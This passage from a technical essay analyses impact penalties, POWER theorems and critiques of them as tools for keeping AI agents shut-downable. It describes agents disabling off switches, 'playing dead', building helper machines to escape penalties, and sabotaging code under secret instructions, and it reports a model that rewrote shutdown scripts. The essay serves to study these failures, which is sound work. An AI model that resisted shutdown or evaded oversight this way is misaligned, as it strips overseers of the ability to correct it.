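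*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also describes a model in which what is possible differs from what is likely. People estimate an unknown number from their own noisy measurements and from an AI's estimate. The AI bases its estimate on their beliefs, but they treat it as independent evidence and so count their own evidence twice. Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's belief. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. The probability that people's beliefs converge on the truth is 1 if nλ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and 0 if it is greater. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in. An extreme enough measurement could still bring the group back to the truth at any time, so the true belief never becomes unreachable, and lock-in is "irreversible" only in the sense that lasting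 recovery has probability 0.

The same paper looks for early signs of this in 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward at all three of the model updates the researchers could examine. Over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

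## Penalizing lost options: relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

The formula AG EF p is either true or false, so it doesn't distinguish small permanent losses from large ones. Suppose a kitchen robot has to make an omelette, and "the eggs are whole" is one of the alternatives to protect. The formula forbids the omelette. If someone lets the robot break an egg anyway, the formula is false whether or not the robot then sets the kitchen on fire.

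A graded penalty avoids both problems. The robot loses points in proportion to the options it destroys, so the reward for the omelette can outweigh the loss of an egg. But a large enough reward can also outweigh a large loss. Researchers developed these penalties mainly against *side effects*, which are damage an agent does because nobody thought to mention it in the reward, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room.

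### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as γ^N, where N is the fewest steps an agent needs to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has reachability 0.729, and a state with no path to it has reachability 0. With γ = 1, distance doesn't matter. If transitions are random, R is the expected value of γ^N.

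The penalty compares the current state c with a baseline state b, for instance the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

d(c; b) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

Relative reachability computes how much reachability each state s in the set S of all states has lost compared with the baseline, counting any gain as zero. The average of these losses is the penalty d. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β is a weight that the designer chooses.

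In the switch example, suppose "continue" counts as doing nothing, γ = 1, and reachability includes the human's moves as well as the AI's. Doing nothing at W leads to H, from which all four states of the version with "cut" are reachable. Only C is reachable from C, so cutting the switch loses three of the four states and gets a penalty of ¾. "Bypass" gets no penalty, because every state is still reachable from B. Clearing the forest loses three of six states and gets a penalty of ½.

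A simpler measure would penalize only the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, but it has the same problem as in the omelette example. In one test environment, a box blocks the agent's way. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push it back later, but it ends up on the wrong side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. If it pushes the box down, the box gets permanently stuck in a corner. The simpler measure gives both actions the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route and pushes the box into the corner. Relative reachability penalizes that action more, so the agent takes the longer route.

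Counting states also gives odd results. In a room with many vases, each either whole or broken, breaking one loses half of all the states, breaking two loses three quarters, and breaking three loses seven eighths, so the penalty for the first vase is larger than for any number of later ones. A permanent scratch on the table also loses half the states, which may be as many as permanently disabling an off switch would lose. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and independent of human values.

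### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, measures the agent's ability to pursue goals rather than its ability to reach states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe designers who write a reward, watch the agent, and correct the reward when they see a mistake. If the agent runs a factory and has already wrecked the equipment, the correction is useless. They want the agent to remain able to pursue the right goal, even though nobody has yet written that goal down. They therefore propose penalizing the agent when it changes its ability to pursue a set of other goals, which can even be random.

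PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

- R is the main reward, which may contain mistakes.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i after action a, that is, the best expected total the agent could still get if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- SCALE is the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. Dividing by it keeps the penalty comparable when the auxiliary rewards are larger or smaller.
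- λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

For a calculation by hand, suppose the human in the switch example is about to press. If the AI continues, the path is W, H, S, S…, and if it cuts the switch, the path is W, C, C…. Its main reward is a single point for a job that it finishes two steps from now, provided it is still running. With γ = 0.9 that point is worth 0.81 today, and the AI can earn it only by cutting. There are two auxiliary goals:

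| One point for every step in which | Best total after "continue" | Best total after "cut" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| the AI is running | 1.9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| the switch is in place | 10 | 1 | 9 |

PENALTY is 17.1 and SCALE is 11.9. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the scaled penalty for cutting is 0.67 × 17.1/11.9, or about 0.96. This is more than 0.81, so the AI leaves its switch alone and the human turns the AI off. With λ = 0.5, the scaled penalty would be 0.72, and the AI would cut.

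The result also depends on the vertical bars in the formula, which make gains count as well as losses. Relative reachability counts only losses. If AUP did the same, only the change of 9 would count, the penalty for cutting would be about 0.51, and the AI would cut. An AI that escapes shutdown can do more than it could if it were off, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't include this gain. Turner and colleagues count any change for this reason. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that this also penalizes improvements, which makes the agent less able to bring about changes that people want.

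The AI is penalized for the cut only once, but it can keep earning a reward. If it earned one point for every step of work instead of a single point for a job, cutting would raise its total from 1.9 to 10, and λ would have to be above 5.6 to prevent the cut. But λ can also be too high. In an environment that ends when the agent finishes its task, finishing reduces every attainable utility to zero, so PENALTY equals SCALE, a reward of 1 shrinks to 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes if λ is above 1.

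### The choice of baseline

Both penalties need a state for comparison, and each of the usual choices creates an incentive of its own.

| Baseline | The comparison state is the one | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | in which the agent began | The agent stops changes that others make |
| Inaction | that would exist if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good results |
| Stepwise inaction | that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent ignores some delayed damage |

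Krakovna and colleagues use a small model of a sushi restaurant to show the problem with using the starting state as the baseline. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, who eats it at the end. After that, no state containing the dish is reachable. An agent that compares outcomes with the starting state can avoid this loss by taking the dish off the belt, and it did so with either relative reachability or AUP's measure.

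With the inaction baseline, the customer gets her sushi, since she would have eaten it without the agent too. But this baseline causes a problem when a vase on a conveyor belt will break at the end and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so after the rescue the intact vase counts as a difference, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Its best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt so that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. AXRP host Daniel Filan gives a more extreme example in his interview with Turner (AXRP (2021)), in which an AI cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

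The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by reversing it. In the 2018 experiments, every penalty with this baseline kept the vase safe. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability kept the vase safe only when it used γ = 1 and counted only losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so that version doesn't penalize the rescue, and the agent has no penalty to offset.

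But the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the agent does next, so by the time it hits the ground, a broken vase is the default. Designers can handle this with *rollouts*. Before the agent acts, a model simulates the action followed by a period of doing nothing, and compares the outcome with that of doing nothing from the start.

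Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline either. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes, so an AI driver compared against that outcome could spill coffee in the car without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "follow the road" as a better default for this case, but they don't know how to define such defaults in general.

### The off switch in the gridworlds

Turner and colleagues compared several versions of AUP with relative reachability on small grids, where an agent can move in four directions or do nothing. The agents had up to 20 steps to reach a goal square, except in the vase test, where the reward was for rescuing the vase. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions. Each grid allowed one side effect, which the main reward didn't mention:

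| Agent | Wedges a crate | Bumps into a person | Disables its off switch | Puts the vase back | Blocks a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline with rollouts | no | no | no | no | no |
| AUP without rollouts | no | no | yes | no | no |
| AUP, losses only | no | no | yes | no | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | no | no | no | yes | no |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | no | no | yes | no | yes |
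| Relative reachability | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| No penalty | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

In the off-switch test, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it has disabled the switch, and it can't reach the goal without disabling it. The agent should therefore fail at its task. Full AUP was the only method that passed all five tests.

The version without rollouts failed the off-switch test because the agent had more than one chance to disable the switch, whereas in the calculation above it had only one. If the agent can still cut the switch at the next step, doing nothing now barely reduces its ability to keep running, so cutting the switch now incurs almost no penalty. With a rollout, the penalty compares the two cases after the deadline, when the agent is running in one and off in the other.

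Krakovna and colleagues ran the same off-switch environment with the inaction baseline and confirmed that counting gains matters. With either relative reachability or AUP's measure, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty counted any change. The result didn't carry over to another environment, in which an interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode.

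The random goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in the crate test. Turner told AXRP that when he wrote the paper, he had only an intuitive explanation, that abilities tend to rise and fall together. An agent that dies can't pursue any goal, and one that becomes faster can pursue most goals better. His attempt to explain this formally led to his work on POWER, the subject of the next section.

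### Shutdown only by default

AUP passed the off-switch test because the agent would be shut down there if it did nothing. Shutdown would leave it unable to do anything, so staying on was a large change from that default.

Suppose the human in the switch example is content and will always wait. "Continue" and "cut" both let the AI run forever, so the auxiliary goal of running totals 10 either way and the change is 0. Cutting is still penalized, but only because the designer happened to include a goal about the switch, and nothing in the penalty represents the human's option to press it.

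The default also matters when shutdown requires the AI's cooperation. Suppose that, instead of pressing a switch, the human asks the AI to save its work and power down. If the AI does nothing, it keeps running. If it complies, its total for the goal of running falls from 10 to 1, and it incurs a penalty for the change. The same penalty that stopped the AI from avoiding shutdown now discourages it from shutting itself down. This follows from the design, since Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down.

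Turner has considered making the default depend on the human's decision. "Doing nothing" could mean having engineers inspect the agent's plan and then waiting for a month or two. If they would reject the plan and turn the agent off, the agent's ability under the default is low, so going ahead with the plan would be a large change in ability. He told AXRP that he had since become more pessimistic about using AUP for such ambitious purposes. He thinks AUP helps with the off switch in fairly narrow cases and does little against manipulation, and he wouldn't call a capable AUP agent corrigible.

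### SafeLife

The first grids had dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earned points for building gray patterns or removing red cells. The side effect was damage to green patterns, which the reward ignored. Turner and colleagues measured this damage by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent.

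Random rewards over so many states would have been too hard to learn, so they used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could obtain. The agent then trained on its task with the penalty. The table compares AUP, which uses the learning algorithm PPO, with PPO without a penalty.

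| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, with more green cells around | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Turner and colleagues also tried a crude penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It led to less damage than AUP on the second and third tasks, but it usually earned nothing on the fourth. The world changes by itself in that task, so the starting-state baseline again penalized changes the agent did not cause.

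Some of the results remained unexplained. AUP did well with one auxiliary goal and badly with four or eight, although in theory more goals should give more protection. Increasing λ first made the agent more cautious and then stopped it from moving. Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents mainly on levels from their training. None of the four tasks included an off switch, so SafeLife provides evidence about side effects but not about correction.

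### Calibrating the penalty

AUP has no rule for choosing λ. Turner and colleagues suggested lowering it step by step until the agent does something useful. Turner later worried that if several companies did this with very capable systems, each would feel pressure to allow a little more impact than its competitors, and he expected one of them to go too far.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, name this as one of three limits of AUP. The other two are that AUP needs the best attainable total for every auxiliary goal, which is hard to compute, and that it gives no formal guarantee about how often the agent does something bad.

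They keep the shape of the penalty and replace its contents. Instead of attainable utilities, they use scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, simple rules or anything else that produces a number. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default action. There is no scaling term, because λ now adjusts itself after every action:

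λ_new = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so λ stays level if one action in twenty is harmful.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most α plus (D/η + 1)/n, where D is how far λ would have to rise from its initial value before the agent always chose the default. The bound holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless, that every other action has some penalty, and that someone finds out after each action whether it did harm. If D is 3 and η is 0.3, the extra term is 11/n, or 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions.

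They tested the method on 300 software tasks in which a coding agent sometimes had secret instructions to insert a security flaw and weaker models reviewed its work:

| Condition | Flawed code accepted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

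The method met its targets closely, but at the 5 percent target the agent solved only slightly more tasks than it would have by always choosing the default. In a text-based game where players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others, the agent committed violations in 10.9 percent of steps with a 10 percent target, compared with 21.5 percent without oversight.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method, which has an adjustable λ, with AUP at a fixed λ. The test was a grid where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter, and the agent should avoid harming them. Both methods harmed animals at nearly the same rate, but the adjustable one earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one 62, because a fixed λ can't suit both seasons.

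All this makes the penalty more practical, but it no longer measures options. An overseer can score anything, so the score reflects the loss of an off switch only if the overseer takes that loss into account. A long-run rate is also the wrong target for preventing lock-in. An AI that destroys its off switch once in 1,000 actions has a loss rate of only 0.1 percent, but it can't be shut down again. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should accompany a check on each action.

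Such checks exist for language-model agents. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the risks of these agents' actions during model evaluation, but some tools now intervene while the agent works. *POLAR* (2026) scores each action's reversibility from 0 to 1. An action that another action exactly undoes gets its full weight. If people can only compensate for an action, its score falls as the loss grows, and if the action permanently uses something up, its score is 0. This is a graded form of reachability based on descriptions of each tool instead of learned values.

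### Whose abilities the penalty protects

A vase matters because people want to put flowers in it, but AUP protects the robot's ability to do things with vases. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also criticizes AUP for protecting the agent's own options. When Filan raised this objection on AXRP, Turner replied that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. As a partial defense, he added that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do what they want, then they can get what they want through the robot. This is reasonable for a factory assistant, but it assumes that people can correct the robot, and Turner agreed that AUP's usefulness depends on this. AUP therefore can't define corrigibility, because it presupposes it.

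*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows that an agent can also avoid the penalty by building a second machine that pursues the main goal while the agent's own abilities stay the same. The post finds that this gets around penalties that use the stepwise baseline, even with many kinds of rollout. Under the inaction baseline, the result depends on whether the penalty counts gains or losses in ability. A penalty on gains fails if the agent gives up control of the helper machine, because the helper's power then doesn't count as the agent's. A penalty on losses works better, since the agent has to keep its old abilities, either directly or by giving the helper orders.

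Helpers are one case of a more general weakness. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. It may then enter a state that would otherwise have given it too much power. Soares and colleagues' fourth condition addresses helpers directly by requiring any agent an AI creates to be corrigible too, but AUP has no equivalent. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) accordingly presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says that he has no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

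### Future tasks and other people's changes

The choice of baseline also affects how an agent treats changes it didn't make. With the stepwise baseline, whatever follows from the agent's last action becomes the new default. This is useful when the agent does something wrong and people correct it, because the agent has no reason to resist. But the baseline treats human corrections and natural events the same way. Suppose an agent opens the door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default, and closing the door counts as a change. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no incentive to close it.

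*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) bases its measure on one reason to care about side effects, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, the agent can't put flowers in a vase that it has broken. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for how quickly it could complete a random future task, such as reaching a particular state.

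On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to take the sushi from the customer, since some future tasks involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. By their definition, the extra reward creates an incentive to interfere if an agent given only that reward could do better than by following its default policy.

Krakovna and colleagues address this by adding an imaginary second agent that has followed the default policy from the start. When a future task arrives, both agents attempt it, and the real agent gets the reward only when both have finished. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary agent needs m, the reward is the smaller of γ^n and γ^m. Tasks that would have been impossible under the default policy give no reward, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi. They prove that in deterministic environments, this reward creates no incentive to interfere.

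In the gridworld experiments, the version with the imaginary agent avoided interference and side effects wherever the reward could be computed exactly. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. In the hardest puzzle, it caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. It interfered with the sushi in about 5 percent of episodes, compared with 64 percent for the version without the imaginary agent.

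The imaginary agent starts at the beginning and never opens the door, so its vase stays whole and the real agent has a reason to close the door. But the old problems of the inaction baseline should return too. Krakovna and colleagues show that in deterministic environments their reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability with that baseline, and those incentives led the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

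The extra reward also counts only losses. If the default is shutdown, the imaginary agent is off and can complete almost no future task. The real agent then gets almost no extra reward whether it lets itself be turned off or disables its off switch, so its choice depends on the main reward, which is higher if it disables the switch.

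## POWER: how many goals a state keeps achievable

POWER assigns each state a number that measures how well an agent could do from there, on average over many goals. It builds on the observation that most goals become easier or harder together. The main theorems about POWER concern the agent's best policy, which avoids shutdown for most goals, in a particular sense of "most".

### The definition

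Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a common view in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, a goal is a reward function R, and the attainable utility V*(s) is the best expected total the agent can get from state s. They average this over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

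Here E is the average over D, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change the reward for being there. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. Their sum, γ/(1 − γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the formula multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ to make the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore an average reward per step, and it lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do.

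Suppose D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent can move from s to any of k end states, and it stays forever in the one it chooses. It will choose the end with the highest reward, so POWER is the expected highest of k draws:

1. A single draw is at most x with probability x, so all k draws are at most x with probability xᵏ.
2. The highest draw is therefore above x with probability 1 − xᵏ.
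3. The expected value of the highest draw is the area under this curve between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(k + 1), or k/(k + 1).

| End states within reach | POWER |
|---|---|
| 1 (after shutdown) | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 99 | 99/100 |

If the ends are one step away, these values are exact for every γ. If they are further away, the rewards along the route also count, but their weight approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. Each additional end adds less than the one before, and going from one end to three raises POWER more than going from three to ninety-nine.

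Turner and colleagues also prove that if two states lead to each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, for rewards between 0 and 1. So when γ is close to 1, meaning the agent cares about the distant future, a move it can immediately undo barely changes its POWER. A permanent loss of alternatives, which is lock-in from the agent's side, can change it a great deal.

The definition assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. Likewise, the robber who didn't know the code to the safe had a policy that would open it. Turner and colleagues offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal, so an agent also gains power by learning.

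### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on the choice of D. If every reward function drawn from D gives shutdown a reward of 1 and every other state 0, then shutdown has the highest possible POWER. A claim that shutdown generally has little POWER therefore needs a way of comparing reward functions that doesn't favor any state in advance.

The comparison works by counting permutations. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Three utilities, 10, 5 and 0, can go to these three outcomes in six ways:

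| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Staying alive is best in four of the six. A reward function's *orbit* is the set of all its permutations. A statement holds "for most reward functions" if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many members as it is false for. Each permutation counts equally, regardless of how likely anyone would be to build an agent with that reward.

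For larger environments, the theorems need a symmetry condition. Every policy produces a list of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. Let F(s) be the set of all such lists the agent can produce from s. F(s) *contains a copy* of F(t) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every list in F(t) into a list in F(s). For example, suppose t leads to ends a and b, while s leads to ends c, d and e. Swapping t with s, a with c, and b with d turns everything the agent can do from t into something it can do from s, with e left over.

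Under this condition, s is at least as good as t for most reward functions:

1. Take any reward function under which the agent does better from t than from s.
2. Swap the rewards of the paired states. Whatever the agent could earn from t, it can now earn from s.
3. Whatever the agent can now earn from t, it could have earned from s before the swap, and that was the lower amount.
4. So after the swap the agent does better from s. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each one that favors t has its own partner that favors s.

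The same argument works for distributions, so s has at least as much POWER as t for most choices of D. If permuting the states leaves D unchanged, as it does for the uniform draws, the inequality holds for that D.

A similar result applies to actions. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, the first action keeps more options open and is optimal for most reward functions. This assumes that the agent can't reach either set of states another way. Otherwise, the optimal action can lead to a state with less POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a state with POWER 3/4 gives access to three end states, and a state with POWER 2/3 gives more direct access to two of them. With uniform rewards, going to the state with less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3, because the only reason to go to the other state is to reach its extra end state.

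### Why avoiding shutdown follows

The result on shutdown concerns agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, so only where they end up matters. If an agent could either shut down or stay forever in some other state, swapping the rewards of those two states turns any reward function that favors shutdown into one that favors the alternative. So for most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than shutdown is best.

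This also holds for any other single state, such as the exact center of a room. A robot will tend not to stay there forever, but it may well pass through on the way to somewhere else. It can't pass through shutdown, because no action leads out of that state. An agent that does best by ending up in some other state must therefore avoid shutdown entirely.

If shutdown is one of n possible ends, all with different rewards, it is the best of them in 1/n of the permutations of the rewards, as in Turner's example with correction and n places. In Pac-Man, a living player can reach thousands of ends. However, Turner and colleagues' theorem guarantees only the weak majority, and they left open how much stronger the tendency becomes with many more options. They also conjectured that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

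### Agents that aren't optimal

Turner and Tadepalli proved a numerical lower bound without assuming that the agent is optimal. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever a setting makes A more likely than B, some permutation of the setting makes B more likely than A. If n permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings in each orbit (all the permutations of one setting) favor B as favor A.

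In Pac-Man, a procedure that maximizes utility can be retargeted from death to survival in two ways, so at least twice as many settings favor survival as favor death. A procedure that always walks into the ghost, whatever its setting, can't be retargeted. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. If an agent maximizes its immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions favor one of the other four moves as favor "down". Turner's dissertation summarizes the result as a tendency that gets stronger as more power is at stake.

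The theorem's generality limits what we can infer from it about motives. A procedure that picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random also counts as retargetable. It "tends to seek power" because it survives two times in three, even though it has no goal. The tendency is a property of the whole collection of possible settings. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because people want systems they can direct to many tasks.

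### Counting states and counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that the theorems' conclusions depend heavily on how a modeler divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it, so we could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between one dream and another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

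The switch example has the same problem. As drawn, C and S are each a single state that repeats forever, so both have POWER 1/2, and the count gives the AI no reason to cut its switch. If the modeler divides C into three permanent jobs, its POWER rises to 3/4, and if the modeler divides S into 99 dreams, its POWER rises to 99/100. One can reply that a running AI really can bring about many outcomes that goals might distinguish, while an AI that is off can't. I think this is true of most goals people would give an AI, but it is an assumption about goals, which the theorems were meant to avoid.

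Thorstad's other main objection is that counting permutations of an agent's values doesn't show how likely the agent is to end up with any of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more permutations that favor crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, most permutations of the values of an AI that accepts shutdown would make it resist, but training doesn't choose among permutations at random. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward and that some permutations are more likely than others.

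Current models' goals don't look randomly drawn either. An AI with a randomly drawn goal would prefer shutdown about 1% of the time if shutdown were one of a hundred possible end states. In the tests described in the first section, models almost always obeyed shutdown requests, while DeepSeek's model often rewrote shutdown scripts. It did so much less often with guardrails. The tests differ too much for a close comparison, but the wide range of results suggests that training and guardrails matter far more than the number of possible end states. The theorems are still useful as a warning about what happens if training leaves the goal to chance.

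### From useful to likely

As the first section noted, an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, uses decision theory to examine what an agent with randomly selected desires would do. He proves that, in a single choice between two acts, random desires are as likely to favor one as the other. Each act's expected utility is a weighted average of how much the agent wants the possible outcomes. If these desires are independent and symmetric around the same mean, either average is equally likely to be higher. With three or more acts, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. An act with many possible outcomes averages over many desires, so its expected utility is usually close to the mean and less often the highest. In one illustration, the agent's probabilities of choosing each of three acts are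 38, 33 and 29 percent.

In sequential decisions, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, in line with the theorems on POWER. But he finds no bias towards survival or acquiring resources as such. Keeping a highly disruptive agent alive, for example, may leave more to chance than ending its life. He also lets the agent care about the choice itself, a possibility that a reward for end states alone leaves out. An AI that wants to calculate digits of π may therefore not want to interrupt its calculations to conquer the world.

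*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds more truth in the original idea. It allows any utility function over final outcomes, so its results don't depend on discounted rewards. If one situation offers every probability distribution over outcomes that another offers, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first situation. If the additional distributions extend the original set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first situation.

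Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that for such choices, no complete ranking by power can predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might have two kinds of influence over four outcomes. It can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

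| Goal | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favoring one |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome (0, all others 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Get one good outcome (1, all others 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-to-please agent prefers the first kind of influence, and a hard-to-please agent prefers the second. POWER can rank every pair of states only because someone has already chosen D.

The exception is nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It is attractive for almost every goal, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would have to give up a lot to pursue it. Tarsney therefore thinks that the theory predicts more about an AI with a good chance of such power than about one among many competitors. He does not claim that real AI systems have random goals. Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe needs the further premise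 that an agent that values its options would disempower humanity for them, since an agent can also seek POWER for a benign goal such as saving the whales.

### Starting from an agent that accepts shutdown

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* starts with an agent that is known to shut down, rather than with a count of possible goals, and examines how far the environment can change before the agent stops shutting down. It does this for two kinds of agent.

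For agents that are close to optimal, it measures the distance between two environments by matching up their states. The environments are close if matched states have similar rewards and lead to similar states with similar probabilities. If every policy that scores within ε of the best reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches it in at most N + 1 steps on average.

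This holds only if no other state closely resembles shutdown, because otherwise the agent can "play dead". In the counterexample, every move that used to lead to shutdown leads instead to a state that looks almost the same, but from which the agent has a tiny chance of escaping at each step. The change to the environment can be arbitrarily small, yet no near-optimal policy ever reaches shutdown. AG EF off fails in the new environment, and the backward search would detect this immediately unless the model's builder had labeled the imitation "off".

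The other result covers a fixed policy, such as a language model, whose states include the model's internal representation of its input. For small enough changes, the probability of shutdown drops by at most the size of the change multiplied by a constant. With one shutdown state, that constant is m(1 + m), where m is 1/(1 − λ) and λ gets closer to 1 the longer the agent takes to shut down. The constant is 110 for λ = 0.9 and 10,100 for λ = 0.99, so the guarantee weakens quickly as agents take longer to shut down. More capable models are also better at telling tests from real use, which moves their representations of the two further apart.

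### Power-seeking with a working switch

In all these theorems, the options belong to the agent, so "preserve options" is an ambiguous instruction. It could mean that the AI should protect its own ability to act, which for most reward functions favors avoiding shutdown, or that it should protect people's ability to act (the next section covers attempts to measure this). These goals conflict when the AI keeps its own options by removing a human's option to shut it down. They don't always conflict, though. In an example from Tarsney, friends order a pizza together, and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's.

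Requiring that shutdown always remain reachable protects one human option, but it doesn't prevent the AI from seeking power. Suppose that in the basic switch example, the AI can buy land in a town with 99 plots. Each time it is at W, one plot comes up for sale, and either the AI or a resident buys it. All sales are final. The AI then continues to H, where the human can press the switch or wait. After the last sale, the AI chooses a project and works on it forever, still returning to H at every other step. Each plot it owns makes one project possible, and one more project needs no land.

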